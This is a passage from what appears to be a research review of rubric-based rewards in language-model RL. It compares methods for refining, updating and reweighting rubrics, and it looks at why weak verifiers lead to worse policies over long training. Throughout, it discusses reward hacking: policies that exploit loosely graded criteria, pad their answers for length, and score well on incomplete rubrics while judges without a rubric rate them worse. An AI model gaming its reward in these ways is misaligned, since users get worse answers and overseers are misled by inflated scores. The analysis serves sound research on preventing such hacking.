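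The method therefore has a model compare the two highest-scoring answers to a prompt, identify what separates them, and add that to the rubric. In one medical case, two good answers tied until the model added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GPT-4.1-mini as the verifier throughout, so only the rubrics changed. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the "great" ones came from Gemini 2.5 Pro or, in the last row, a mix of strong models.

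| Rubric | HealthBench | PRBench finance |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 0.300 | 0.269 |
| Refined on one pair of good answers | 0.291 | 0.269 |
| Refined on one pair of great answers | 0.316 | 0.284 |
| Refined on four pairs of great answers | 0.335 | 0.296 |
| Refined on four pairs of great and diverse answers | 0.351 | 0.302 |

Better rubrics raised the HealthBench score by 5 points with the same verifier. In the Scale AI runs, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier raised it by 4 points at step 450. The two experiments used different policies and prompts, but they suggest that improving the rubric can help as much as improving the verifier. Part of the gain from better rubrics probably comes from knowledge in the stronger models' answers, which the policy learns through the new criteria.

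In longer runs, policies trained on the first rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. The best rubrics delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. They may also leave most of the imbalance between content and errors, since only 6.6% of the refinements introduced penalties or prohibitions. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how long the answers became.

*RubricArmor* (2026) also repairs rubrics before training. It describes a complementary method, Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each step so that the rubric varies during training. This could reduce the reward from exploiting a single badly graded criterion, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers.

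### Changing the rubric during training

A rubric written in advance can't cover every habit the policy will develop. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) therefore uses a model to compare candidate answers during training and turn their differences into new criteria. In the paper's example, the rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers earn full marks, although one adds a true but unnecessary remark about solubility. Comparing the answers can reveal this difference, and a new criterion can then penalise the remark.

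This comes closest to addressing the imbalance in the Scale AI rubrics, because the new criteria can describe faults that have just appeared in the policy's outputs. Its weakness is that it relies on a model to judge which differences matter. If that model is biased toward long answers, the new criteria may reward length too. He et al. had a similar aim when they added criteria against reward hacking in AdvancedIF.

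Updating a rubric can also solve a different problem, where the policy comes to meet the criteria so well that many of its answers tie at high scores. In the training runs of *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), every answer scored at least 0.8 in about three-quarters of the groups. Among groups whose answers all tied, 95.5% tied at 0.8 or above and 2.2% at 0.2 or below. Harder criteria would break these ties and restore the training signal, but they wouldn't necessarily make the rubric a better description of a good answer.

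### Adapting the weights to the policy

Another approach keeps the criteria and changes their weights. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, sampled answers from untrained policies and found that about half of the criteria gave no training signal, because either every answer to the prompt met them (17% to 26% of criteria) or none did (20% to 33%). Heavily weighted criteria were no more useful for training than lightly weighted ones.

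Their method, POW3R, gives more weight to criteria on which the answers differ. Within each category of the rubric, such as completeness or accuracy, it calculates:

target factor = 0.5 + 0.5 × (standard deviation of the criterion's verdicts ÷ weighted average for the category)

It limits the target factor to between 0.67 and 1.5, and moves a fifth of the way towards the target after each pass through the data. Suppose a category has criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points. All the answers meet the first, half meet the second and none meets the third. The target factors are 0.67, 1.5 and 0.67, so the second criterion's share of the category's weight would rise from 30% to 49% if the factors reached their targets.

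If that category were the whole rubric, the change would have no effect, because the answers differ on only one criterion and GRPO's standardisation removes any rescaling. POW3R affects training when several criteria separate the answers, because it changes how much each one counts. The wider spread of rewards that the paper reports, 25% to 37% before standardisation, is therefore not by itself evidence of a better training signal.

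The table gives scores on 500 hard HealthBench tasks, averaged over three runs for each trained policy. "Balanced" means that all categories count equally, but the weights within each category stay fixed.

| Policy | Untrained | Ordinary weights | Balanced | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.8 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

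POW3R beat ordinary weights by 1.6 to 3.1 points, though balancing the categories accounted for a good part of this. On questions about images, it led by about 2 points and reached the same scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. An outside comparison in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found a smaller benefit. That paper's method estimates each criterion's difficulty and how well it separates answers, as exam designers do for their questions. It beat ordinary GRPO by 1.7 points and POW3R by 0.8, so POW3R led ordinary GRPO by 0.9. The typical answer was also 11% to 48% shorter than with ordinary GRPO, so higher rubric scores don't have to come with longer answers.

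POW3R gives more weight to criteria on which the verifier's verdicts vary, so verifier noise could increase a criterion's weight. If no answer meets a criterion but the verifier passes 20% of them at random, the verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5. Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verifier biases would affect the weights too. They measured success mainly by rubric scores from a model in the same family as the training verifier, and didn't use judges without a rubric. A policy that learns an incomplete rubric faster may also start exploiting its gaps sooner.

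### Why another study found cheap verifiers sufficient

The decline under GPT-4o-mini seems to conflict with the good results that Plesner and colleagues got from inexpensive verifiers. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this.

| Medical experiments | Mahmoud and colleagues | Plesner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training verifiers | 2 | 12 |
| Agreement with reference judges | 83% and 92% | 52% to 85% on hard tasks |
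| Length of training | about 475 steps, a million answers | about 100 steps, 96,000 answers |
| Rubrics used in training | Model-written, from RubricHub | Physician-written, from HealthBench |
| Final scoring | With and without a rubric | With a rubric only |

The two studies' agreement figures are not directly comparable. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the reference judges 92% of the time in one study and 82% in the other, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B shows a similar gap. The studies used different prompts, rubrics and ways of combining the judges' verdicts. Measured as in the second study, GPT-4o-mini's 83% agreement in medicine might be closer to 73%, near the level of Ministral 14B. The policy trained with Ministral scored 5 points below the best one on hard tasks, so weak verifiers led to worse policies in that study too.

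The most accurate of the 12 verifiers, Gemma 4 31B, was also inexpensive, so a developer can follow both studies by choosing a verifier that is inexpensive and accurate. The smaller Gemma is harder to fit into this account, because training with it produced one of the best policies even though its accuracy was only 79%.

The length of training probably explains more. The HealthBench scores in the Scale AI study show how much of the strong verifier's gain the weak one had delivered at each point:

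- **Step 50**: 99%
- **Step 100**: 78%
- **Step 450**: 62%

By step 50, the policy had also generated about as many answers as one of Plesner and colleagues' policies did in a full run. If Mahmoud and colleagues had stopped there, they would have concluded that the choice of verifier made no difference. But steps and answers are imperfect measures of how much a policy has been optimized against its verifier. Plesner and colleagues' runs had no effective KL penalty, and the best of them raised the 8B policy's HealthBench score by more than the longer runs did.

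The rubrics could matter because HealthBench gives more weight to avoiding faults than RubricHub does. A policy training on HealthBench loses points for more kinds of bad content, so it might pad its answers less. But the finance and law answers also grew much longer under expert-written rubrics, so such rubrics don't prevent padding on their own.

The choice of measure affects what each study could detect. Plesner and colleagues scored their policies only against rubrics, so a policy that had learned to satisfy an incomplete rubric would have looked like a success. By rubric score, even GPT-4o-mini was a useful verifier, since the policy trained with it finished 6 points above the untrained model. The strongest evidence of harm came from the judges without a rubric. Nobody has yet used such judges to score the policies trained with the Gemma verifiers, or trained those policies for several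 hundred steps.
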